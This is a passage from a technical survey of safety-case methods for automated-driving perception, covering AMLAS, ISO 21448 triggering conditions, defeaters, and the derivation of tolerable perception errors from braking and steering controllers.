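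For the detector itself, they suggest filling in the argument with patterns from AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out its six stages, using a detector of road signs as their example. Applied to the LiDAR detector, the stages would run as follows:

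1. **Scoping.** The team records the detector's role in the vehicle, the environment it works in and the hazards to which it can contribute.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the detector, such as a limit on consecutive misses, and shows that the two are equivalent.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies the data for training, validation and testing, which partly takes the place of a written specification.
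4. **Model learning.** The team trains candidate models and justifies how it did so.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on data it did not see in training.
6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the detector still meets the vehicle's safety requirements once it runs as part of the vehicle.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and after a bad result the team returns to an earlier stage. For instance, if verification shows too many misses in low sun, the team may change the requirement in stage 2 and collect more data in stage 3.

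AMLAS thus gives G7 much more structure than a single test report would. But it starts from the vehicle's safety requirements, so engineers need a hazard analysis and a risk limit first. It deals mainly with components that learn from labelled examples before release. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that few software tools support AMLAS and that it does not fully address systems that keep learning in use.

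The third set comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, provide templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor component and changes to the system over time. They write in Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE) notation instead of GSN and allow only five kinds of step:

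- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one.
- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a claim mathematically.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test result or other item of evidence.

Each step also needs a side claim that justifies it. In the stopped-car argument, the arithmetic in G8 is a calculation step, and its side claim would be that every crash falls under either p or q. A reviewer can challenge the side claim directly, for instance by pointing out that a breach might cause two crashes.

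The Adelard templates suit a partly learned system because they cover the sensor and its monitor separately as well as how the two perform together. They take more work to use, however, because Bloomfield and colleagues regard a template as support for the developer's own reasoning rather than a form to fill in. A developer who wants a ready-made structure for company processes will get more from the Open Autonomy framework.

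A developer could reasonably take the top level from the Open Autonomy framework, build G7 with AMLAS and use Adelard's side claims to test the links between those two parts. None of the three provides the values of p, q and L.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 add

ISO/PAS 8800 covers much the same ground as AMLAS but is written to work with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 safety lifecycle, which begins with an assurance argument and safety requirements, then moves to data management and model development. Developers derive the requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and insufficiencies found in operation. For example, if a vehicle in service fails to detect a dark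 car in rain, developers should add a new requirement for the detector. The British standards body BSI has published a worked application, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025).

ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the linking argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes it for assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle's risk limit down into error rates for the AI component. The paper says this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. A developer therefore has to settle p before using ISO/PAS 8800 to show that the detector meets it.

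ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using it with UL 4600. UL 4600 gives the safety case its structure of claims, while ISO/TS 5083 adds risk criteria, validation metrics, layers of verification and monitoring after release. In the stopped-car argument, ISO/TS 5083 would mostly help the developer choose L and plan the tests behind G3 and G7.

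### Practice outside road vehicles

Other industries have used safety cases for much longer, often because the law requires them. Wagner and Carlan trace the idea to British rules from 1989 on major hazards in the chemical industry, and Paterson and colleagues list nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the fields whose standards or regulations now require safety cases. US carmakers had more freedom. Beuse and Lieu (2023) wrote in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* that no federal vehicle safety standard set performance requirements for automated driving, so the developer Aurora had chosen to write a safety case. In defence, Adelard wrote its templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory assuming that users would have to satisfy British regulations, including military ones. Adelard also held two workshops at which defence officials and outside experts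 challenged the draft arguments, a step that UL 4600 leaves to the developer and its assessor. For medical devices, Koopman compares UL 4600 to a standard for infusion pumps, which helps manufacturers avoid overlooking known hazards.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

The most serious criticism of safety cases also comes from long experience. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence to the contrary. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

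The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, but that the people who prepared this one had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades. A developer whose detector has covered millions of miles without a serious crash could easily make the same assumption about G7.

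Beuse and Lieu fear that legally requiring safety cases would make this worse by turning them into a "check-the-box exercise". They want companies to publish their cases voluntarily. Aurora has an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, and the companies with the weakest cases would not volunteer to publish them. But the Nimrod case supports part of their concern, because its writers produced the required document without doing the thinking it was meant to record.

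Bloomfield and Rushby's answer, in a method they call Assurance 2.0, is to make the search for objections part of the case. Authors and reviewers record defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim may be false or its support inadequate, and then answer them. Adelard's templates use the same approach and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it without showing that it is false. For G7, they might look like this:

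- **Rebutting:** In recordings from wet evenings, the detector breaks the contract more than p times per hour. The developer has to improve the detector, accept a higher p or restrict the operational design domain.
- **Undercutting:** The people who labelled the test recordings also labelled the training data, so they may have left out the same cars in both. The true rate of misses could be above or below p. The developer can have a separate team label a sample again and compare the results.

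In both cases, the answer adds new evidence or a changed claim to the argument, where the assessor can see it. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim under review is false. This gives some reviewers the task that Leveson recommends.

Defeaters reduce the bias only if the people looking for them want to find them. A team that believes in its detector may record weak objections and answer them easily, so outsiders should contribute some of the entries. Wagner and Carlan, for example, invite anyone to send them defeaters for their framework. There is also no agreed way to calculate how much doubt remains after the answers. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect many developers to settle for a judgement that confidence is "adequate". An assessor can still check whether the recorded defeaters changed anything. If a long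 list of defeaters against G7 has never led to a new test, a different limit or a change in the detector, the developer has probably not looked hard enough.

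## Finding the conditions that make perception fail

Two goals in the stopped-car argument depend on the conditions the vehicle meets on the road. G5 is the claim that the hazard log is complete enough, and G7 is the claim that the detector rarely breaks its contract. The log includes rain on a dark car because anyone would think of it. The developer also has to look for much less obvious conditions, and ISO 21448 provides a structure for that search.

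### From triggering condition to harm

In ISO 21448, an accident without a fault has a chain of causes. For the stopped car it could run like this:

1. **Triggering condition:** Rain falls on a dark car.
2. **Functional insufficiency:** The detector needs more laser points than the wet car reflects, so it misses the car for several frames.
3. **Hazardous behaviour:** The vehicle keeps its speed when it should brake.
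4. **Harm:** The vehicle hits the car and injures people.

The sequence from perception failure to accident can stop at any step. The detector may miss an object in a few frames without delaying the brakes, and a vehicle that fails to brake does no harm if the car ahead drives off in time. Developers can therefore prevent an accident without improving the detector, for example by changing the controller or lowering the vehicle's speed.

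The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: a dark car in rain | Area 1: a pale car in dry daylight |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: a car on a trailer, if nobody has tested one and the detector misses it | Area 4: a car with a roof box, if nobody has tested one and the detector finds it |

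Developers want area 1 to be as large as possible. They shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use, and area 3 by searching for unknown scenarios. A scenario can be unknown even when every condition in it is familiar (Adee, 2023, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*). For example, a team may have tested the detector in rain and at long distance, but never both together.

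### What Clause 7 asks for

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers identifying functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. It has separate headings for planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. In the example pipeline, the planning analysis would cover the tracker and the braking rule, including the case of the car standing half in the lane. The analysis of sensors and actuators would cover the LiDAR in rain and the brakes on a steep descent. The detector fits best with the LiDAR, because the detector's errors depend on what the laser returns.

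Under the clause, the team then judges whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. In the standard's flowchart, which Adee reproduces, the team goes on to plan verification and validation if it is. Otherwise, the team must modify the system, restrict its use or arrange for a driver to take over, and then review the specification again. Because the team is judging the whole system's response, a missed frame may be acceptable, but it is not acceptable for the controller to ignore a correct detection.

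The standard refers to three established methods for this analysis, and Adee finds gaps in each:

- **Cause tree analysis** adapts fault trees, which trace a hazard back to its causes. It assumes that a cause is either present or absent, always has its effect and is independent of the other causes. Rain varies in strength, causes a miss only some of the time, and darkens the sky and wets the road at once.
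- **Failure mode and effect analysis** takes one failure at a time. It can overlook a car that the detector would find in rain or at long distance, but not in both.
- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** starts from unsafe control actions, such as not braking before a collision, and looks for what could lead to them. This suits a readable controller, because an analyst can look up which inputs stop the rule from braking. But experts still have to think of the conditions behind those inputs, and the method has no way to record that a condition causes a miss only sometimes.

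### Components with a low safety rating

Some teams leave components out of this analysis because of their rating under ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. If a hazard falls below the lowest safety integrity level, its rating is QM, for "quality management", and the component needs no special functional-safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argues that such components still need SOTIF analysis.

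One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The vehicle is on a similar road beside the motorway, but perception places it on the motorway. The system offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the vehicle leaves its lane. Under ISO 26262, the engineers rated this unintended activation QM (quality management) because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. Under ISO 21448, they scored the same event 2 out of 3 for both severity and controllability. Since both scores are above zero, they have to assess the remaining risk.

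The argument is sound because a QM rating concerns malfunctions, and nothing in the example malfunctions. The driver is also a poor safeguard against a mistake that the system gives no sign of making. But the example shows only that the analysis is needed. The engineers assumed, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk was too high, and did not measure it.

### Tracing a perception error through the controller

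A condition that weakens perception is a triggering condition only if the resulting error causes the controller to behave hazardously. When the controller's rules are human-readable, an analyst can often work this out by reading them, without running tests.

The table shows how three conditions affect the example pipeline, using hypothetical detector errors. The vehicle travels at 20 m/s and brakes according to the sample RSS values, so it needs 59 metres to stop. The tracker still requires two reports before it lists a car.

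| Condition | Insufficiency | Output error | Controller's reaction | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on a dark car | Wet, dark paint returns too few laser points | Seven missed frames before each report, starting at 80 metres | The tracker lists the car at 48 metres, and the rule brakes late | Collision at about 9 m/s |
| Far distance | The beams spread out, so few of them hit the car | No box until 55 metres | The tracker lists the car at 53 metres, and the rule brakes late | Collision at about 7 m/s |
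| A car on a trailer | The training data contains few such shapes | A box in the right place with the label "other" | The rule considers only boxes labelled "car" and never brakes | Collision at 20 m/s |

In the rain row, the outcome depends on the length of the runs of missed frames. With runs of four, the tracker lists the car at 60 metres, which is just in time. With runs of five, which the original contract allowed, it lists the car too late. Rain that causes runs of four therefore breaks the perception contract, which now allows runs of at most three, but is not a triggering condition for this hazard.

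The detector could miss every car beyond 100 metres without affecting safety, because the rule would not brake that early. Late detection becomes dangerous if the first box appears at less than about 61 metres, since the vehicle travels two metres before the second report.

The trailer row depends on one line of code, the check for the label "car". If engineers change the rule to brake for any stopped object in the lane, the wrong label no longer matters. This removes a triggering condition without changing the detector, but the engineers now have to check whether the vehicle brakes for drifting litter. The same cause can also produce another error. If the detector draws its box around the carried car and leaves out the trailer bed behind it, the rule will measure the distance to the wrong point.

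The same kind of reading can also show that a condition is harmless. Suppose spray from a lorry produces a false box for a single frame. The tracker waits for a second report before it acts on a box, so it ignores this one and the vehicle doesn't brake.

### When the driving model is not readable

Without readable rules, engineers have to measure how each condition affects the driving. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this in *When and How Severely* for Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation of it. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips and repeated each one under eight disturbances: four levels of random noise, two densities of fog, a darker picture and a brighter one. They counted a noise level as safe if the average error of the planned path rose by less than 15%.

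The researchers tested levels up to 70, and the highest safe level across all clips was 50. When they analysed six kinds of manoeuvre separately, lane keeping and following another vehicle had the same limit of 50, but passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections stayed within the 15% even at 70. A single limit was therefore too conservative for four of the six. The researchers suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out clearly enough to be recognised despite the noise, whereas following a car requires continuously estimating its distance.

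The evidence for this is uneven. When the researchers resampled their clips 10,000 times, right turns reached level 70 in 97.5% of the draws and passing in 86.6%, but intersections did so in only 58.0% and stop signals in 56.2%. The right-turn result is based on only 40 clips. Among the clips with a named manoeuvre, the average error at level 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the permitted 2.209, so the overall limit was 50 rather than 70. That limit would be too high for a seventh manoeuvre, nudging to the right, which failed above level 30, but the researchers had only seven clips of it.

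Their result on severity matters more for a safety case. They grouped the disturbed runs in which the model changed its written explanation by how far the planned path moved. The share of these runs in the two worst groups was 11.8% at stop signals, 8.8% at intersections and 2.9% for lane keeping. A developer who raised the noise limit at stop signals would therefore allow more noise where failures tend to be large. The groups are only a rough guide to harm, because they measure how far the path moved, not whether the vehicle collided with anything. An entry in a list of triggering conditions should name the manoeuvre and the likely severity along with the condition. "Rain" alone is too vague even for the stopped-car vehicle, because the effect depends on the vehicle's speed.

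### Ways of searching

All of this analysis starts from a condition that somebody has already identified. Developers have several ways to find more such conditions. A car on a trailer is a useful test of these methods because it is legal, uncommon and easy to forget.

**Guide words.** In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), experts combine each property of a system with guide words such as "no", "less" or "as well as" and ask what the combination could mean. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues) applies this method to camera vision. It describes the light, the air, the objects, the camera and the algorithm with 52 parameters and combines these with 17 guide words. For example, "no" applied to reflection gives a surface that reflects no light. The 884 combinations led to 947 entries and took a year to work through. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel,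 2023) puts the list at over 1,000. The entries describe real difficulties, since six algorithms that judge depth from pairs of images performed clearly worse on them than on average.

The guide word "as well as" might lead someone to think of one car on top of another, but the method depends on a person making that connection. It also doesn't show how common a condition is. A team applying it to LiDAR would have to redo at least the entries on light sources, because a LiDAR supplies its own light.

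An ontology is an organised vocabulary of what a scene can contain. Rau, Becker and Brewer, in *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, built a simple one for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It has 200 variables: 31 that hold for a whole trip (such as the type of road), 44 local features (such as curves), 75 temporary conditions (such as rain) and 50 threats (such as a stalled vehicle). Even if each variable could only be present or absent, there would be more than 10^60 combinations. The researchers therefore start from a hazard and a system weakness and keep only the variables that could connect the two. On a motorway, for example, the only junctions left to consider are toll booths and ramps.

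NHTSA also published *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a full analysis of a hypothetical Level 3 system that keeps and changes lanes on highways. It identifies four hazards: leaving the lane or road, moving into an occupied lane, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system. It lists possible triggering events for the camera, the radar, the GPS and maps, and nine algorithms that use their data. It also lists ways the driver may fail to notice a warning, misjudge it or respond wrongly. Because the system was hypothetical, these are candidates for testing rather than observed failures. The lists don't cover LiDAR, so a team that uses it has to add its own triggering events.

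Rau and colleagues describe a scenario that such an analysis can find. Snow hides the lane markings, so the system falls back on landmarks such as guard rails. But the same snow sticks to the radar and stops it from detecting the rails, so the vehicle drifts out of its lane. An analysis that considered one failure at a time would probably have counted the landmarks as a working backup.

An ontology includes a car on a trailer only if someone has added it. Rau and colleagues drew many of their variables from a database of fatal US crashes that does not separate human drivers from automated ones, so their list may lack things that confuse a detector but not a person.

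**Bayesian networks.** A Bayesian network is a diagram of which factors influence which, with probabilities attached. Adee built one for a LiDAR car detector much like the one in the example. Experts judged that occlusion, reflections and being partly outside the field of view affect whether a car is missed, and that weather affects reflections. Adee estimated the probabilities from a test car's recordings, separately for each patch of road around it. The detector missed cars more often when other objects hid most of them. Rain raised the miss rate only slightly, which Adee attributes to the rain in the recordings being light, so the result is not evidence that heavy rain has little effect.

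A program searched for scenes that were very improbable according to the network, and experts examined them for causes missing from the diagram. They suggested traffic density in 20 scenes, vehicle dimensions in 20 and cars on trailers in five. In eight, they suspected that the labels were wrong. Adding traffic density to the network cut the number of improbable scenes by about a quarter, so the experts kept it. They could not test cars on trailers in the same way because the recordings had no labels for them.

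The new factor also changed an earlier result. Dense traffic causes both occlusion and misses, which distorts the apparent effect of occlusion. In one patch of road, the miss rate for largely hidden cars was 0.79 in the raw data and 0.95 after correcting for traffic density. A team with a limit of 0.8 would have accepted the raw figure. The corrected figure depends on the experts having drawn the right arrows in the network, and Adee accepts that nobody can show such a network to be complete. The data also contains too few examples of rare conditions such as tunnel lighting.

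*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a method in which one language model writes test scenarios and another criticises them. A simulator runs each scenario. If the scenario causes enough failures, the first model writes variations on it; otherwise, the model tries something new. The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The robot ran 50 times in each of 512 scenarios from this method and 512 from each of two random generators. It completed about 80% of its runs in the random scenarios. In the language models' scenarios, it completed fewer runs and had more collisions.

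However, the agents searched a narrower range. They usually chose the largest permitted number of obstacles, sometimes exceeded it, and arranged them in neat patterns such as arcs. Hodge and colleagues have no absolute measure of coverage and recommend using the agents alongside random generation.

They find triggering conditions by grouping the descriptions that the language model writes for its scenarios. One group was "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point". But the lowest-scoring layout was a revision in which, according to its description, the model had thinned out the obstacles near the start to leave a clear corridor. A description records what the model intended, so a safety engineer still has to check the layout and find out what the robot did. For a car detector, a language model may well propose a car on a trailer, but the test is useful only if the simulated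 laser returns mislead the detector in the way real ones would.

Road data can reveal conditions that nobody imagined. Adee's experts found the cars on trailers by looking at recordings, but nearly all those recordings came from highways, so the experts could say little about city streets. If the people labelling the data overlook the same car as the detector, comparing the detector's output with the labels also shows no error.

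A team that can use only two methods should combine a list, such as guide words or an ontology, with recordings from the road. The list helps identify familiar physical conditions that the test car has not yet driven in, such as heavy rain, and the recordings help reveal odd objects that no expert would think to list.

### Arguing about conditions nobody has found

Adee argues that a developer can never rule out unknown triggering conditions on open roads and should address them in the safety case. ISO 21448 does not require a complete list of these conditions. At one step in its flowchart, the team judges whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough, and it can support that judgment in three ways.

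The team can count the hours a vehicle drives without meeting a new hazardous condition. If the vehicle meets such conditions at random, r times per hour on average, the chance of meeting none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So 30,000 hours without a new hazardous condition support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle meets fewer than one per 10,000 hours on average. The team has to fix the test period in advance, drive in the same mix of conditions the finished vehicle will face, and be able to recognise a new hazardous condition.

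Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many triggering conditions both missed. Suppose guide words produce 40 conditions and road recordings produce 30, with 24 on both lists. The recordings then contain 60% of the conditions that the guide words found. If they also contain 60% of all conditions, the total is 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is usually too low, because a condition that is hard to find by one method tends to be hard to find by the other, but a small overlap clearly indicates that the search should continue.

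The third argument works only because people can read the interface and the controller. Nobody can list every cause of a perception error, but the detector can pass on only a few kinds of error. It can leave out a box, add a false one, get a position, size or label wrong, or deliver the list late. An unknown condition can affect the controller only through one of these errors or a sequence of them, and an analyst can work out how the controller will respond. The argument works for hazards that a box can represent, such as stopped cars, but would not work for a flooded dip in the road. It also limits only what an unknown condition can do to the vehicle, not how often the condition occurs.

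## Deriving the perception errors the controller can tolerate

The limits in the perception contract for the stopped car were hypothetical. A developer has to justify real limits, and can derive them by working backwards from the controller to find which detector outputs would lead it to do something dangerous. This doesn't require looking inside the detector.

### Working backwards from a braking rule

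Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. Its controller brakes when the measured distance to a stopped car falls to 60 metres. With perfect perception, the vehicle stops 10 metres short of the car.

Perception errors use up those 10 metres:

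1. If perception overstates the distance by e metres, the car is really 60 − e metres away when the measurement reaches 60.
2. If the report reaches the rule t seconds late, the vehicle travels another 20t metres. This delay includes any time the tracker takes to confirm the car.
3. The vehicle therefore starts to react at 60 − e − 20t metres, which must be at least 50. The errors are tolerable while e + 20t ≤ 10.

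If the overestimate is 4 metres, the controller can tolerate a delay of 0.3 seconds, but if it is 10 metres, the controller can tolerate no delay. Separate limits, such as e ≤ 4 and t ≤ 0.3, are easier to test, but they exclude some safe detectors. A detector with an error of 1 metre and a delay of 0.4 seconds would fail the delay limit, although it uses only 9 of the 10 metres.

The tolerance also depends heavily on speed:

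| Speed | Stopping distance | Tolerable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | e + 10t ≤ 45 |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | e + 15t ≤ 30 |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | e + 20t ≤ 10 |
| 22 m/s | 59.4 m | e + 22t ≤ 0.6 |

Slightly above 22 m/s, the vehicle hits the car even with perfect perception. A better detector cannot prevent the collision, so the developer has to change the rule or cap the speed. Engineers should therefore check the controller with perfect perception before they derive a contract from it.

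The formula limits only overestimates. An underestimate makes the vehicle brake early, which does not cause this crash but may cause one with the traffic behind. The contract for that hazard needs a separate limit on underestimates.

### Invariants and sets of safe outputs

Real controllers act many times a second, and an error at one step changes the state in which the next step starts. Engineers deal with this by finding an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the stopped car, one candidate is every combination of distance and speed from which the vehicle can still stop in time. To prove that a set is an invariant, engineers only have to show that the system stays in the set after a single step from any state in it. It follows by induction that the system never leaves the set, as in the RSS proof.

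To allow for imperfect perception, the safety analysis replaces the network with a function M that gives a set of possible outputs for each true state x. The system is then safe if two conditions hold. The first, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* calls correctness, is that the next state stays in the invariant whichever output in M(x) the controller receives. The second, conformance, is that the real network's output always lies in M(x). Engineers can prove correctness from the controller's code and a model of the vehicle, but they can only test conformance. In the stopped-car argument, correctness supports the conditional claim G3, and conformance is the subject of G7.

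Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built such sets for a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane. A network finds the lane markings in a camera image, and software turns them into the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. A readable formula then sets the steering. The researchers worked in four steps:

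1. They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into cells, for example 0.3 metres by 3 degrees.
2. In each cell, they ran the network on at least 300 images and fitted a linear formula that predicts its output from the truth. The formula captures any systematic bias.
3. An optimisation program looked for the output nearest to that prediction that would make the controller break the invariant. Every output closer than this is safe, so M(x) is a circle around the prediction.
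4. A program checker confirmed that the controller's code preserves the invariant for every output in the circles.

They then measured how often the network's outputs fell inside the circles. With the finest cells, the share exceeded 90% in several places but was very low in a band of cells through the middle. The band appeared because the invariant required that the vehicle's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. A vehicle that is already centred and straight has no error, so any mistake increases it, and the safe circle shrinks to nothing. The band moved when they used a different error formula. If a detector keeps breaking its contract, the developer should therefore check, before retraining anything, whether the invariant is stricter than safety requires.

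The share rose when the researchers tested only on two-lane roads, where the network's outputs varied less. A narrower operational design domain can make a contract easier to satisfy. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions and conditions evenly rather than by how often they occur in driving.

### Building the error bound into the controller

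A developer can also redesign the controller to allow for errors. Control engineers often describe safety with a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, such as the distance to the car ahead minus 5 metres. It is a control barrier function if the controller can always find an action u that satisfies

A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. A(x) is the part that does not depend on the controller, and B(x)u is the effect of the action. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

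The controller does not know x, only an estimate x̂. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) add a penalty for the error. In the notation above, their condition is

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(K₁ + K₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate and ‖u‖ is the size of the action. K₁ limits how fast A and α(h) can change between nearby states, and K₂ does the same for B. If this condition holds for the estimated state, the ordinary condition holds for the true state.

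Suppose a controller sets the vehicle's speed u directly, has to stay 5 metres from a stopped car and uses α(h) = 0.5h. The condition then reduces to u ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 5 − ε), where d̂ is the measured distance. At a measured 45 metres, the vehicle may drive at 20 m/s if ε is zero and at 15 m/s if ε is 10 metres. If ε is 40 metres, it has to stand still. The controller treats the stopped car as if it were ε metres nearer than measured, so a poor detector makes the vehicle drive more slowly rather than less safely.

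The same mathematics gives a contract. The controller can find a safe action if, at every safe state x,

ε(x) < ½ max{‖B(x)‖/K₂, (A(x) + α(h(x)))/K₁}.

The tolerance is large where the action strongly affects the margin, or where the system would stay safe without any action. Dean and colleagues suggest collecting more training data where the tolerance is small.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, with limits on how far and how fast it may tip. In the first test, the measured pitch angle was always wrong by 0.2. Starting from the same position, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier controller but stayed inside under the robust one. They then trained a model on 800 camera images to estimate position and pitch, set ε to 0.2 and got the same result. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound,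 so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

Engineers often add a slack term to such a controller so that it can always find an action. The controller may then violate the condition when no action satisfies it. An assessor who sees a proof of this kind should check whether the deployed controller has a slack term.

### The weakest assumption: aircraft taxiing

A limit on the size of every error is stricter than necessary, because many large errors do no harm. In the braking example, the detector could place the car at 500 metres when it is really at 80, and the vehicle would still have time to stop. If the rule keeps the brakes on once braking has started, the weakest condition on perception that prevents the crash is that the detector gives at least one reading of 60 metres or less before the true distance falls below 50.

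*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for computing such conditions automatically. It applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same system. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error from a camera image. The controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

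The method leaves out the camera and the network altogether:

1. The researchers divide distance and heading into ranges. The coarsest version has three of each, which gives nine possible estimates.
2. They model the controller and the aircraft's movement, and confirm that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is correct.
3. They let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and a program finds every sequence that leads to a failure.
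4. The program removes those sequences. The remaining ones form the weakest assumption: the modelled system is safe with any network that keeps to it, and unsafe with any network that does not.

Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. Three of the nine estimates are safe. One is correct, one has the correct heading but puts the aircraft near the line, and one has the correct distance but a straight heading. The controller turns left in all three cases, so the two mistakes don't change its action.

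The researchers also list error rates for a version of TaxiNet, based on 11,108 images. They model errors in distance and heading as independent. By those figures, the network's estimate in this situation is correct about 31% of the time and safe about 74% of the time. The derived contract is much easier to meet than a requirement for correct estimates, but this network would still violate it on about one image in four.

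Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the derived conditions to help write requirements for the network. These requirements refer to the aircraft's true position, so testers can apply them to labelled images, but the aircraft cannot check them while taxiing.

The researchers therefore derive a second version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. It has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft, so it is small enough for people to read. With 101 distance ranges instead of three, it has 301 states, and a laptop took 82 seconds to compute it. But it is stricter than the first version, and the probability that the estimates violate it approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Both versions rest on a simplified model in which the aircraft moves in steps from one range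 to another, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the real aircraft behaves like the model.

### Correcting the estimate during operation

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) describes a way to use a contract while the vehicle is driving. A contract gives the outputs that a true state could produce. The software uses it in reverse to infer the set of true states that could have produced a given output. It then picks the riskiest state in that set, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead, and passes it to the controller. If the true state is in the set and the controller is safe with perfect perception, the corrected system is safe too.

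They tested the method in a driving simulator on a vehicle that keeps its lane and follows another car. One network found the car ahead and another found the lane. To learn the sets, the researchers trained a third network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios:

- With perfect perception, the vehicle was safe in all 54.
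- With the learned perception alone, it was safe in 9, all of them in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane.
- With the correction, it was also safe in 33 of those 45, or 73%.

In the scenarios the method made safe, the vehicle took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe by constantly stopping. In the 12 remaining failures, the true state had at some point been outside the inferred set. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data, but the proof requires 100%.

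The results also differ by controller. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method, 12 of 15 with the second and 6 of 15 with the third. The steering method evidently affects how much perception error the vehicle can tolerate, so a developer should compare controllers before paying for a better detector.

The researchers deliberately chose extreme fog and rain for five of the six kinds of weather, so the 73% is not a success rate for ordinary driving. The paper's car detector and latest references also date from 2023, so newer networks might fail less often. The greater difficulty for a safety case is that the correction depends on another learned network. The developer has to add a claim that the inferred set contains the true state, and support it with separate tests.

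### Missed and invented objects

Most of these methods apply to systems that estimate a fixed set of numbers, such as a distance and an angle. An object detector instead outputs a list of boxes that varies in length, and its worst errors are missing or invented boxes. In one of the foggy scenes in the 2026 paper, the detector failed to find a vehicle, so there is no measured distance to correct.

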